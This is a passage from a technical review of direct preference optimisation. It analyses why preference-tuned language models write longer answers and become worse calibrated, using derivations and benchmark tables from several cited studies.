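| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5, Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | 6.51 | 6.12 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9, Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | 6.51 | 6.74 |
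| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95, Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | 6.51 | 6.44 |
| SLIME, Llama 3.2 3B | MT-Bench | 4.92 | 5.49 |
| SLIME, Gemma 3 4B | MT-Bench | 5.15 | 6.15 |

DPO-Shift gives the best evidence on this question, because changing f changes the chosen probability in steps while the rest of the method stays the same. The chosen answers are most probable at f = 0.5, but that setting has the lowest MT-Bench score on both models that Yang and colleagues trained. On Llama 3, three of the ten fixed values of f beat DPO. On Qwen2 7B, none did, though f = 0.95 tied with it. The scores don't rise steadily as f falls, as they should if the chosen probability determined them.

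Yang and colleagues report better results when an AI judge compares the two models' answers directly. But the judge is also given the dataset's reference answer and favours answers close to it, which helps a method that keeps such answers likely. Mouiche and Bahi use a similar judge, and their gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons in all 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate. Each win rate comes from only 30 prompts, so chance can shift it by about nine points, and the 32 results are not independent because they share prompts and models. Mouiche and Bahi describe the study as a pilot and note that samples from both DPO and Gate-DPO often fell into repetition. In one comparison, a DPO answer about the sea won despite repeating the word "flat" more than 50 times, because the gated model had written about 3D modelling.

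BDPO's gains of 1.6 to 2.5 points are consistent but small. Each figure comes from a single run, and with IFEval's 541 prompts, a score near 25% has a standard error of nearly two points from prompt sampling alone.

SLIME's gains on MT-Bench are larger, and an ablation links them to the likelihood term. Without it, the Gemma model's score fell from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's 5.15. Removing the penalty on improbable rejected tokens lowered the score less, to 5.74. SLIME's results on Arena-Hard are less consistent. With Llama 3.2, it scored 9.7, below DPO's 11.1.

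Afanasyev and Iov explain SLIME's gains by saying that margin-based losses make a model "unlearn" good answers. They cite SimPO, which lowered the Gemma model's Arena-Hard score from 7.6 to 0.7. But they report only benchmark scores, not log-probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that chosen answers became less likely under SimPO or stayed likely under SLIME.

The likelihood term may also help by teaching the model more good answers. Afanasyev and Iov first fine-tuned each model on one third of UltraFeedback and used the other two thirds for preference tuning, so the term trained the model on answers it had not seen before. Cho and colleagues had already fine-tuned their models on the chosen answers, and the same kind of term added only 0.7 points on IFEval and lowered the GSM8K score. The models and benchmarks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Fine-tuning on the new chosen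 answers without a preference term would show how much of SLIME's gain comes from the extra examples.

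## Longer answers after preference tuning

Models often write longer answers after preference tuning. One possible cause is that annotators, or the AI judges used in their place, prefer long answers. The loss may also favour length more than the labels justify. Or training may shift probability from the labelled answers to other texts that happen to be long.

Preference tuning can make a model's answers longer even when the loss is strictly proper. If 60% of annotators prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers, a strictly proper loss trains the model to predict that preference with probability 0.6. With β = 0.1, DPO turns this modest preference into a large change in the model's output, making the longer answer about 58 times more likely relative to the shorter one than it was before tuning.

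### How little it takes to double an answer

Suppose the reference policy ends its answer after each token with probability 1%, so its answers average 100 tokens. Tuning halves this probability and changes nothing else, which doubles the average length to 200. The log-ratio log(π/π₀) then rises by about 0.005 for every token that continues an answer and falls by log 2 at the end. The fall is the same for all answers, so it cancels in Δ, leaving a difference of about 0.5 nats between two answers whose lengths differ by 100 tokens. With β = 0.1, the forecast probability that annotators prefer the longer answer is 0.513.

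If 51.3% of annotators prefer an answer with 100 extra tokens, the model that minimizes the DPO loss gives answers twice as long. If annotators are indifferent to length, the same doubling raises the expected loss by only 0.0003 nats per pair, so the loss would do little to stop displaced probability from moving to longer texts. It would take about 6,000 such comparisons to tell 51.3% from an even split.

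Real datasets have small length biases. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, report that chosen answers average 79.6 tokens in Anthropic's dialogue data and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. They used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on each dataset with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each trained model. These models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β gave longer answers.

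A gap of 3 or 4 tokens looks too small to explain this, but the KL-penalised objective magnifies it. When rewards differ only a little, the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers equals the covariance of length and reward among answers to the same prompt. If length and reward are also jointly normal, the optimal policy's average length exceeds the reference policy's by that covariance divided by β. The expected growth is therefore

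(average chosen length − average rejected length) / β.

With β = 0.1, this gives 39 extra tokens for dialogue and 27 for summaries, making answers about 1.5 and 1.7 times as long as those in the data. The estimate is rough, and accounting for the long tail of real answer lengths would raise it. It still shows that a proper loss and slightly biased labels could produce much of the observed growth in length.

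### Sums over tokens

The log-ratio in DPO is a sum over tokens. If tuning raises every token's log-probability by 0.02 nats, a 100-token answer gains 2 nats and a 400-token answer gains 8. With β = 0.1, Δ for the pair is 0.6 in favour of the longer answer, which implies a forecast probability of 0.65 that the longer answer is preferred, regardless of what either answer contains.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this makes DPO overestimate the reward of long chosen answers and learn more from them. But DPO gives a pair less weight as Δ grows, so overestimating the chosen answer's reward also reduces that weight. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) plots the loss for 1,000 random pairs and finds that it is larger when the chosen answer is the longer one, which is the opposite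 of what an overestimated reward would produce.

The two accounts are consistent if the sign of the shift can vary. Once likelihood displacement begins, the shift is negative, and a shift of −0.02 nats per token lowers the longer answer's log-probability by 6 nats more than the shorter one's. The loss is 1.04 if annotators chose the longer answer and 0.44 if they chose the shorter one. DPO therefore makes larger updates on pairs whose chosen answer is the longer one.

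This imbalance need not make answers longer in the end. Suppose the labels favour long and short answers equally often, and training can adjust the common shift freely. When the shift is negative, pairs with long chosen answers have more effect on training and raise it. The reverse happens when the shift is positive, so it settles at zero. Summing over tokens makes a preference for length easy to learn, but in this simple case whether the model learns one still depends on the labels.

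The loss has a clearer bias if it uses summed log-probabilities without a reference policy. At an average of −1 nat per token, a 400-token answer initially has a log-probability 300 nats lower than a 100-token one. Even to predict an even split in preferences, the model must assign the two full texts the same probability. DPO avoids this because the longer text's log-probability is also lower under the reference policy, by a similar amount, which the log-ratio subtracts.

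In the *SimPO* experiments, models trained on the same labels but without the division by length wrote long, repetitive text. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model tuned from its base version, removing the division lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9%. On held-out answers, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability per token was 0.82 without the division, 0.34 with it and 0.59 for DPO. Yet DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so this correlation predicts answer length poorly.

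### What the remedies make the model forecast

Park and colleagues change the objective. They subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward, and the usual derivation then gives a DPO loss with

Δ = β log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) + α(n⁺ − n⁻),

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the two answers. The plus sign may look wrong for a penalty. It lets the length term account for part of the annotators' preference, so the policy doesn't have to. The loss is still strictly proper, and σ(Δ) forecasts what annotators choose, including their liking for length. The log-ratios alone forecast what they would choose if each extra token were worth α less to them.

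SimPO compares averages per token instead of sums. Lu and colleagues tried a version that keeps the reference policy and multiplies the difference in averages by the mean length of the two answers. Their main method, SamPO, randomly samples tokens from the longer answer to match the length of the shorter one, then compares the sums. On average, this multiplies the difference in per-token averages by the shorter length. If both answers have the same shift per token, either method gives Δ = 0.

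The methods require different policies to produce the same forecast. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a 400-token answer to a 100-token one, and β = 0.1. Every loss below is lowest when its forecast is 0.6. The last column gives the ratio of the long answer's probability to the short one's at that forecast, divided by the same ratio under the reference policy.

| Loss | Shift in the short answer's tokens | Change in π(long)/π(short) |
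|---|---|---|
| DPO | any | × 58 |
| Length penalty, α = 0.001 | any | × 2.9 |
| Scaled averages | none | × 660 |
| Scaled averages | −0.05 nats each | × 0.0002 |
| SamPO, on average | none | × 11 million |
| SamPO, on average | −0.05 nats each | × 3.4 |

DPO and the length penalty each determine the ratio of the policy's probabilities for the two answers. Averaging determines only the difference between the answers' per-token shifts, so the same correct forecast is compatible with a policy that strongly favours the long answer or one that almost never writes it. Averaging removes length from the forecast but constrains the length of the policy's answers less.

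### Two divergences, two corrections

Zhou and colleagues try to bring these corrections into their theory of proper losses. In Lemma 5.4, they look for the single probability that best represents the n token probabilities in an answer, defined as the one that minimises the total divergence from them. The result is an average of the token probabilities, and the choice of divergence determines which kind of average it is.

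With the Kullback–Leibler divergence it is the geometric mean, whose logarithm is (1/n) log π(y). This is SimPO's score without β. With the Itakura–Saito divergence, which comes from −log p in place of p log p, it is the harmonic mean. One can write its logarithm as

log π(y) + a(y) n,

for some positive a(y), which has the same form as the length term of Park and colleagues.

The resemblance is looser than the formula suggests, because a(y) depends on the answer, while Park and colleagues use one constant for all answers. For two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.286 and the product is 0.1, so a(y) = 0.52. For probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, a(y) is 0.08. Zhou and colleagues note that a(y) depends on length, which they consider a possible bias, and suggest replacing n with n − 1.

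Neither mean is a probability distribution over answers. If a model can write four two-token texts and each token has probability 0.5, the texts' probabilities add up to 1, but their geometric means add up to 2. The lemma therefore justifies the average as a summary of an answer, but it doesn't show that a policy trained on such averages is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

In fact averaging changes that optimum. Suppose the average log-ratio, multiplied by β, matches the reward r(y) up to a constant c for the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

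π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(n(r(y) + c)/β).

This is the KL-penalised optimum for the reward n(r(y) + c). An answer's length n multiplies its reward, and the constant c, which has no effect in DPO, shifts probability between long and short answers. Of two answers of the same quality, the longer is rewarded more if r(y) + c is positive and penalised more if it is negative. The scaled averages and SamPO depart further from the original derivation. Their multiplier depends on both answers in a pair, so the score differences between A and B, B and C, and C and A need not sum to zero, and there may be no single reward function that fits them all.

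### Length and over-optimisation

With Park and colleagues' penalty set to α = 0.01 on the dialogue data, answers stayed much closer to the starting model's length but were still slightly longer. By the earlier estimate, the penalty should have outweighed the label bias and made answers shorter than before tuning, as long as lengths for the same prompt have a standard deviation above 20 tokens. The standard deviation over the whole dataset is about 74 tokens. Biased labels and a fully optimised objective therefore don't seem to explain all the growth.

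The team also regressed the implicit reward, β log(π/π₀), on length. Length explained little of the reward's variance on answers from the dataset but 30% to 46% on the model's own answers. They concluded that DPO exploits length outside its training data. But part of this correlation would appear even if tuning hadn't changed the length of answers. On answers that the policy writes itself, each token adds a positive amount to the log-ratio on average, because that average is a KL divergence, so longer answers tend to have higher implicit rewards.

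Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each of DPO, IPO and SLiC. Length explained more of the log-ratio in the smallest model and in models that stayed closer to the reference. The automatic effect can't easily explain this pattern, because it should shrink near the reference. The average log-ratio per token falls with the square of the policy's change, while its random variation falls only in proportion to that change. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on simple features such as length.

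With all three losses, the win rate against the dataset's summaries first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. Runs with a loose constraint often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The win rate fell less with IPO than with the other two losses, and hardly at all at 6.9 billion parameters. Adding the length penalty to DPO at 2.8 billion parameters didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features that these models over-optimise.

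In Park and colleagues' dialogue run with β = 0.1, DPO's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at the same point. The version with a length penalty kept improving for two passes. It finished with a higher win rate than DPO, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the divergence from the reference model. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favour long ones, so its length bias is unlikely to explain the improvement.

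### Correcting the evaluation

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is meant to remove the judge's preference for longer answers from the results. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the benchmark fits a regression to the judge's preferences and then drops the length term. This resembles the length penalty used in training and has the same weakness when longer answers contain more useful content. The paper also describes work arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, and an alternative benchmark that compares answers of matched length.

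*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content by giving AI judges two kinds of answer pairs, one where the longer answer is a padded version of the shorter and one where the shorter answer is incomplete. Three judges favoured padding, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model slightly favoured the unpadded answer, with a score of −0.12, and picked the complete answer in 96% of the other pairs.

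Reward models also vary in whether they favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on pairs of right and wrong solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. A DeBERTa model chose the right solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model from AllenAI chose it 56.2% of the time when it was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. A developer who uses AI labels therefore can't assume that the labels are biased towards long answers.

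### Changing the labels or the loss

The labels used in preference tuning can affect answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) used DPO on the same answers labelled in two ways, by GPT-4o's judgments and by the size of the model that wrote each answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer on AlpacaEval 2. The loss was the same, so the labels caused the difference, though the two sets of labels may also have differed in how well they tracked quality.

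Lu and colleagues selected two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set and averaged its scores on five benchmarks. DPO averaged 51.0 after training on the first set but 40.6 after training on the second, where its IFEval score dropped to 6.0. SamPO averaged 50.8 and 49.7.

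The paper attributes the drop to DPO underestimating short answers. But length predicts every label in both sets, so a proper loss would also learn from the second set that shorter is better, and with unanimous labels it would keep strengthening that preference. The experiment shows that DPO uses length when length predicts the labels, and that it does so in important part through token sums, but not that DPO would favour longer answers if the labels were neutral about length.

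On the full datasets, the same remedies had very different effects. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

| Method | Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | Pythia 2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 262 | 421 | — | — |
| DPO | 372 | 422 | 250 | 54 |
| Length penalty | 250 | 377 | 246 | 47 |
| SimPO | 336 | 375 | 15 | 32 |
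| SamPO | 339 | 375 | 113 | 70 |

With the same labels and loss, DPO lengthened Tulu's answers by 42% but did not change the length of Llama's. Lu and colleagues point out that Llama had already been through preference tuning. The starting model therefore matters as much as either suspected cause. SamPO removed only 30% of the added length in Tulu's answers, while the scaled averages removed 81%, bringing answers to 283 tokens. SamPO still had the highest length-controlled win rate, at 17.6%, compared with 15.0% for DPO and 14.5% for the scaled averages.

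SimPO's answers were longer than the starting model's for Tulu and shorter for Llama. On the dialogue data, they shrank to 15 tokens. In one case, the dataset's preferred reply offered to send some links, while SimPO's was just "Sure!" We would expect this variation if averaging doesn't determine length, though differences in tuning could also explain it. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's dialogue replies to the starting model's in 79% of cases, so even this judge doesn't always prefer longer replies.

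*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also changed only the loss. The new loss reduces the influence of an answer's extra length on its likelihood, and the paper reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter along with better performance. The shorter outputs don't prove that the original loss added a bias of its own, because a loss that prevents the model from learning the annotators' preference for length would have the same effect.

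*BA-DPO* (2026) illustrates the difficulty using MultiPref, a dataset labelled by people. The length penalty removed 77% to 89% of the growth in answer length under DPO, but the policy then preferred the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length. The penalty had reversed the bias, as would happen if α were larger than the annotators' own preference for length. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's at both model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the judge's scores rose with answer length, from 4.9 for the reference model to 6.7 for SamPO, so they couldn't show whether shortening an answer had made it worse.

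These experiments show that both the labels and the form of the loss affect length, but none isolates the effect of displaced probability. Training on pairs of equally long answers would do so more directly, because the labels couldn't reflect a preference for length and a common shift per token would cancel in Δ. If answers still grew longer, researchers could check whether the model had become less likely to end its answers and whether the growth followed the fall in the labelled answers' probability.

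## Calibration of models before and after preference tuning

Preference tuning can also change how far users can trust a model's confidence, which can mean three different numbers. The first is σ(Δ), the predicted probability that annotators will prefer one answer to another. The second is the probability that the policy assigns to an answer, which we can compare with how often such answers are correct. In a multiple-choice test this may be the probability of a single token, such as the letter A, while in open conversation it is the total probability of all phrasings with the same meaning. The third is the confidence that the model states in words, such as "I'm 90% sure".

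A model trained on preferences can correctly forecast how often one reply beats another and still give a badly wrong probability that an answer is correct. Suppose a model must reply Yes or No when asked whether an answer is correct, and Yes is right for 60% of a group of similar answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right replies, which uses the log score, trains the model to give Yes a probability of 60%. DPO on pairs of right and wrong replies also leads to a forecast that Yes will win 60% of them, but with β = 0.1 it sharpens an evenly split reference policy into one that says Yes 98% of the time. If a user asks for a percentage instead, the reply depends on which percentages the training data favoured as text.

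### Why next-token training should calibrate answers

Nakkiran and colleagues group a model's answers by meaning and call the probability of the most likely meaning the model's *semantic confidence*. They prove that this confidence is calibrated exactly when one kind of adjustment can't lower the model's log loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every phrasing of the most likely meaning by the same factor, which may depend on the confidence, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

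For a model that is 70% confident but only 60% accurate, a factor of e^τ changes the expected log loss by

log(0.7e^τ + 0.3) − 0.6τ.

At τ = 0 the slope is the confidence minus the accuracy, 0.7 − 0.6, so making the top meaning slightly less likely lowers the loss. The best factor, about 0.64, lowers the confidence to 60% and saves about 0.023 nats per question. Because the expression is convex in τ, some factor lowers the loss exactly when confidence and accuracy differ. Nakkiran and colleagues call a model with no such improvement left *locally loss-optimal*. This is a weak requirement, since such a model can still be far from the best possible one in other ways.

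Nakkiran and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that next-token training finds these improvements whenever they are easy to learn. To make "Paris", "It's Paris" and every other phrasing less likely, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token on. Before writing anything, it therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to answer Paris, though not of whether Paris is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted next-token probabilities from running estimates of this kind.

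They tested this account by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. They used five Qwen2.5 models and three answer styles on GSM8K. Where the adapter predicted the answers well, the original model was well calibrated. The adapter did worst when the model reasoned in writing before answering, and calibration errors were large in those cases.

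### What the 650 evaluations found

The main experiment covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 evaluations. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-style mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because they are hard for GPT models). For each question, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies and grouped them by meaning, using another language model to judge equivalence where simple text matching wasn't enough. They took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence.

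Nearly all *base models*, which have had only next-token training, were well calibrated when they answered directly. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many *instruct models*, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, were overconfident. The calibration errors for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 show how much the style of answer matters:

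| Style of answer | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| A single number or phrase | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| A full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Written reasoning first | 0.203 | 0.126 |

An overconfident model's calibration error can't be much larger than its error rate, so a value of 0.947 means the instruct model got almost every question wrong while giving nearly the same reply each time. Such an extreme failure may come from the answer format as much as from ordinary overconfidence.

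Chain-of-thought reasoning harmed calibration in a base model that had not been trained on preference data. On the mathematics questions, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. The most common final answer was almost always right, but it might account for only a modest share of the 50 replies. A model's final answer isn't available until it has done the calculation, so it is hard for the model to learn how to correct its confidence.

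Only one comparison in the study separates the DPO stage from the others. It compares the base Mistral-7B model with the public Zephyr versions of it after supervised fine-tuning (next-token training on example replies) and after DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and supervised versions were better calibrated, as the theory would lead one to expect. However, the DPO stage also introduced new data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The cause given in the abstract of the conference version is "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, whereas in the earlier abstract it was reinforcement learning.

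### Which stage does the damage

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) made the problem widely known. It plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, before and after post-training (all the stages that follow next-token training). Confidence tracked accuracy closely before post-training but much less closely afterward. The two plots can't show which stage of post-training caused the change. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) credits the report with first observing the effect.

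Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration separately for each stage of training and found that it worsened during supervised instruction tuning. They started from LLaMA-7B and tested calibration on predicting ordinary text, completing factual statements from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies generated by a GPT model, harmed calibration the most. Fine-tuning on the same number of conversations written by volunteers did less harm, and the first pass through the data improved calibration on MMLU. Reinforcement learning on the Alpaca-tuned model then made little difference.

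The last result is weaker than it looks because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, and full fine-tuning might have produced a different result. Their instruction-tuning experiments show that LoRA protects calibration, with errors often growing by only about 0.001 as training continued. They also used a reinforcement-learning algorithm with a separate reward model and didn't test DPO.

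Instruction tuning can worsen calibration even though supervised fine-tuning uses the log score, a proper scoring rule, because the log score rewards a match with the texts in the training data. If those texts are narrow or artificial, a model can match them well and still be overconfident on other text. Several passes over a small dataset can also keep lowering the training loss after the loss on new text has begun to rise, and Zhu and colleagues found that calibration usually got worse with each pass. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the overconfidence of many image classifiers in the same way. Developers of these classifiers often keep training for accuracy after the test loss has started to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop.

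Xiao and colleagues class Vicuna-7B as tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, but their appendix describes it only as a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users had shared. Its calibration error on multiple-choice questions was 0.142, not far below the 0.156 to 0.201 of three models that they class as DPO-tuned. If the appendix is right, most of a calibration error this large can arise without preference tuning. The four models don't show how common poor calibration is, because Xiao and colleagues chose them for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama 3.1 model, whose calibration was decent.

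### Measurements from 2026

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the base and instruct versions of six models on MMLU. Each instruct model answered the questions twice, once with the plain prompt used for the base model and once in its usual chat format. The table gives the expected calibration error of the answer letters.

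| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every instruct model was more accurate than its base version and worse calibrated. The average Brier score also rose, from 0.153 to 0.232 in the chat format. Since the Brier score is proper, the instruct models were worse forecasters of their own correctness even though they chose the right letter more often. Gemma 3 4B had reached the limit of overconfidence. It was 58.1% accurate, and a model that was certain of every answer it chose would have an error of 0.419 at that accuracy. (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say that they scored all four options, but values this high are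 possible only if they scored the chosen one.)

The chat format accounts for only a small part of the increase. With the same prompt, the error was on average 0.131 higher for the instruct versions than for the base versions, and the chat format added another 0.027. But the instruct models had been through several stages of post-training, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of those stages.

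Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come closer to isolating the loss. They used the same data, covering seven benchmarks, to train the instruct version of Qwen3 4B further with each of three methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. For four of the benchmarks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label among the permitted ones. For the other three, the model wrote an answer and then judged it, and confidence was the probability of Yes relative to No. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

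| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Calibration error fell under both GRPO and DPO, although the abstract describes both as making confidence less reliable. AUROC rose slightly under GRPO and fell under DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute DPO's lower calibration error to its higher accuracy, which automatically narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA accuracy fell from 54.2% to 53.3% and calibration error still dropped from 0.255 to 0.172.

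The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative. With the same data and starting model, DPO left more than three times as much calibration error. This supports the argument that the two losses give different incentives, but it doesn't show that DPO damages a well-calibrated model, because reinforcement learning had already made the starting model overconfident. The test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training data, so the supervised model's error of 0.034 might be larger on other tasks.

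### Confidence stated in words

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the models for the chance that it was correct, either as a percentage or as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The average error for percentages was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the instruct models in chat format. For phrases it was 0.34 and 0.50. Three quarters of the answers presented are wrong, so a model that always gave 100% would have an error of 0.75.

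Because of this design, the results don't directly contradict Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that an instruct model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities. A model's confidence may be reasonably accurate for its own preferred answer but too high for wrong answers supplied by an experimenter.

When the same answer appeared as the model's own reply instead of the user's suggestion, the average stated percentage rose by 18 points, and confidence expressed in phrases rose by 27 points on the same scale. The model's weights were identical in both cases, so part of the overconfidence comes from the model's role in the conversation.

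Preference data can teach a model to sound confident, and the choice of data can matter as much for stated confidence as the choice of loss. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) traces overconfidence in reinforcement learning to reward models. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it found that these often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Training a model to predict such preferences accurately will pass them on to the policy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses the DPO loss to improve calibration, with pairs in which the preferred answer's confidence better matches whether its claims are correct.

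Evaluation practices also encourage guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Such benchmarks also give a correct guess made with 51% confidence the same credit as one made with 99%. A developer who selects models by these scores has no reason to prefer the better calibrated one.

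### Sharpening, displaced probability or data

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of DPO-tuned models to preference collapse. They describe it as a policy for which

π(y⁺) / (π(y⁺) + π(y⁻))

is larger than the share of people who prefer y⁺, and they suggest that the habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model settles on one letter and ignores the others. Sharpening by a small β can produce such a ratio even when DPO's forecast σ(Δ) is exactly right, so the overconfidence doesn't require overfitting or a faulty forecast.

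Sharpening by β is consistent with the difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, because both methods used the same data. If sharpening is the cause, a larger β should leave a model better calibrated when training runs to completion. None of these comparisons measured calibration at several values of β, so this prediction is untested.

Displaced probability is harder to assess with these measurements. Both Xiao and colleagues and Xie and colleagues divide each option's probability by the total for all permitted options, so the result doesn't show any probability that DPO moves from the four letters to other text. Displacement can affect the result only by changing the proportions among the options, for example if the squeezing effect moves probability to the option that was already most likely. Mouiche and Bahi found that DPO made a small model's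 most likely output more likely, but they didn't check whether that output was correct. Researchers could separate squeezing from sharpening with questions on which the starting model's most likely answer differs from the one the preference data support. Squeezing should raise confidence in the model's original answer, and sharpening in the answer the data support.

The data best explain the damage that Zhu and colleagues found, since changing the instruction set changed the calibration while the loss stayed the same. Severe overconfidence can also arise without a preference loss. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* reports extreme overconfidence after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which grades answers by an automatic check and uses no human preferences. It also reports that when a model reasons before deciding, the token that states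 the decision copies the conclusion of the reasoning and carries no information about confidence. On current evidence, sharpening is the most plausible explanation of what DPO adds, but it can't explain the overconfidence of instruct models in general.

### Whether temperature scaling removes it

*Temperature scaling* divides all the logits by a constant T, which a developer chooses on held-out questions to minimise calibration error. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which option is most likely. If preference tuning had only multiplied every log-odds by 5, setting T = 5 would undo it exactly.

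DPO's optimum adds the log-odds of the preference, divided by β, to the log-odds of the reference policy, so a single temperature T can't always undo the change. With β = 0.1, a forecast that an answer will be preferred 57% of the time adds about 3 to its log-odds. If the reference policy was 60% confident in the favoured answer on one question and 88% on another, the tuned policy will be 97% and 99% confident. Dividing the tuned log-odds by T = 2.5 brings the second figure back to 88% but the first only to 80%, and a T that brings the first back to 60% makes the second far too low.

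Xiao and colleagues chose T using questions from MMLU and two other tests, then measured calibration on further questions from those tests and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Model | Same tests, before | Same tests, after | ARC-Challenge, before | ARC-Challenge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
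| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |

On the original tests, temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error. On ARC-Challenge it removed only 12% for OLMo 2 and 25% for Mistral, but 74% for Vicuna, the model that may have had no preference tuning. With only four models, this difference could be chance, though we would expect it if DPO had changed some questions' log-odds more than others. Some of the remaining error may also predate DPO.

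Temperature scaling can't restore information that a model's confidence has lost. For a choice between Yes and No, dividing the logits by a temperature T changes the confidences but not their order, so AUROC stays the same. When the DPO model of Xie and colleagues judged its own GSM8K answers, its calibration error was 0.047, down from 0.069 before training, but its AUROC had fallen from 0.773 to 0.629. The model was right 94% of the time, so high confidence in every answer was nearly calibrated, even though the model had become much worse at telling its correct answers from its mistakes.

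## Experiments that add a proper score to training

If models become overconfident because their training doesn't reward honest probabilities, adding such a reward should help. Most experiments on this use questions with known answers, so that a program can check whether the model was right.

### A Brier penalty on stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models by reinforcement learning to reason in writing, give an answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

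c − (q − c)².

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) starts with the usual reward for correctness and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence.

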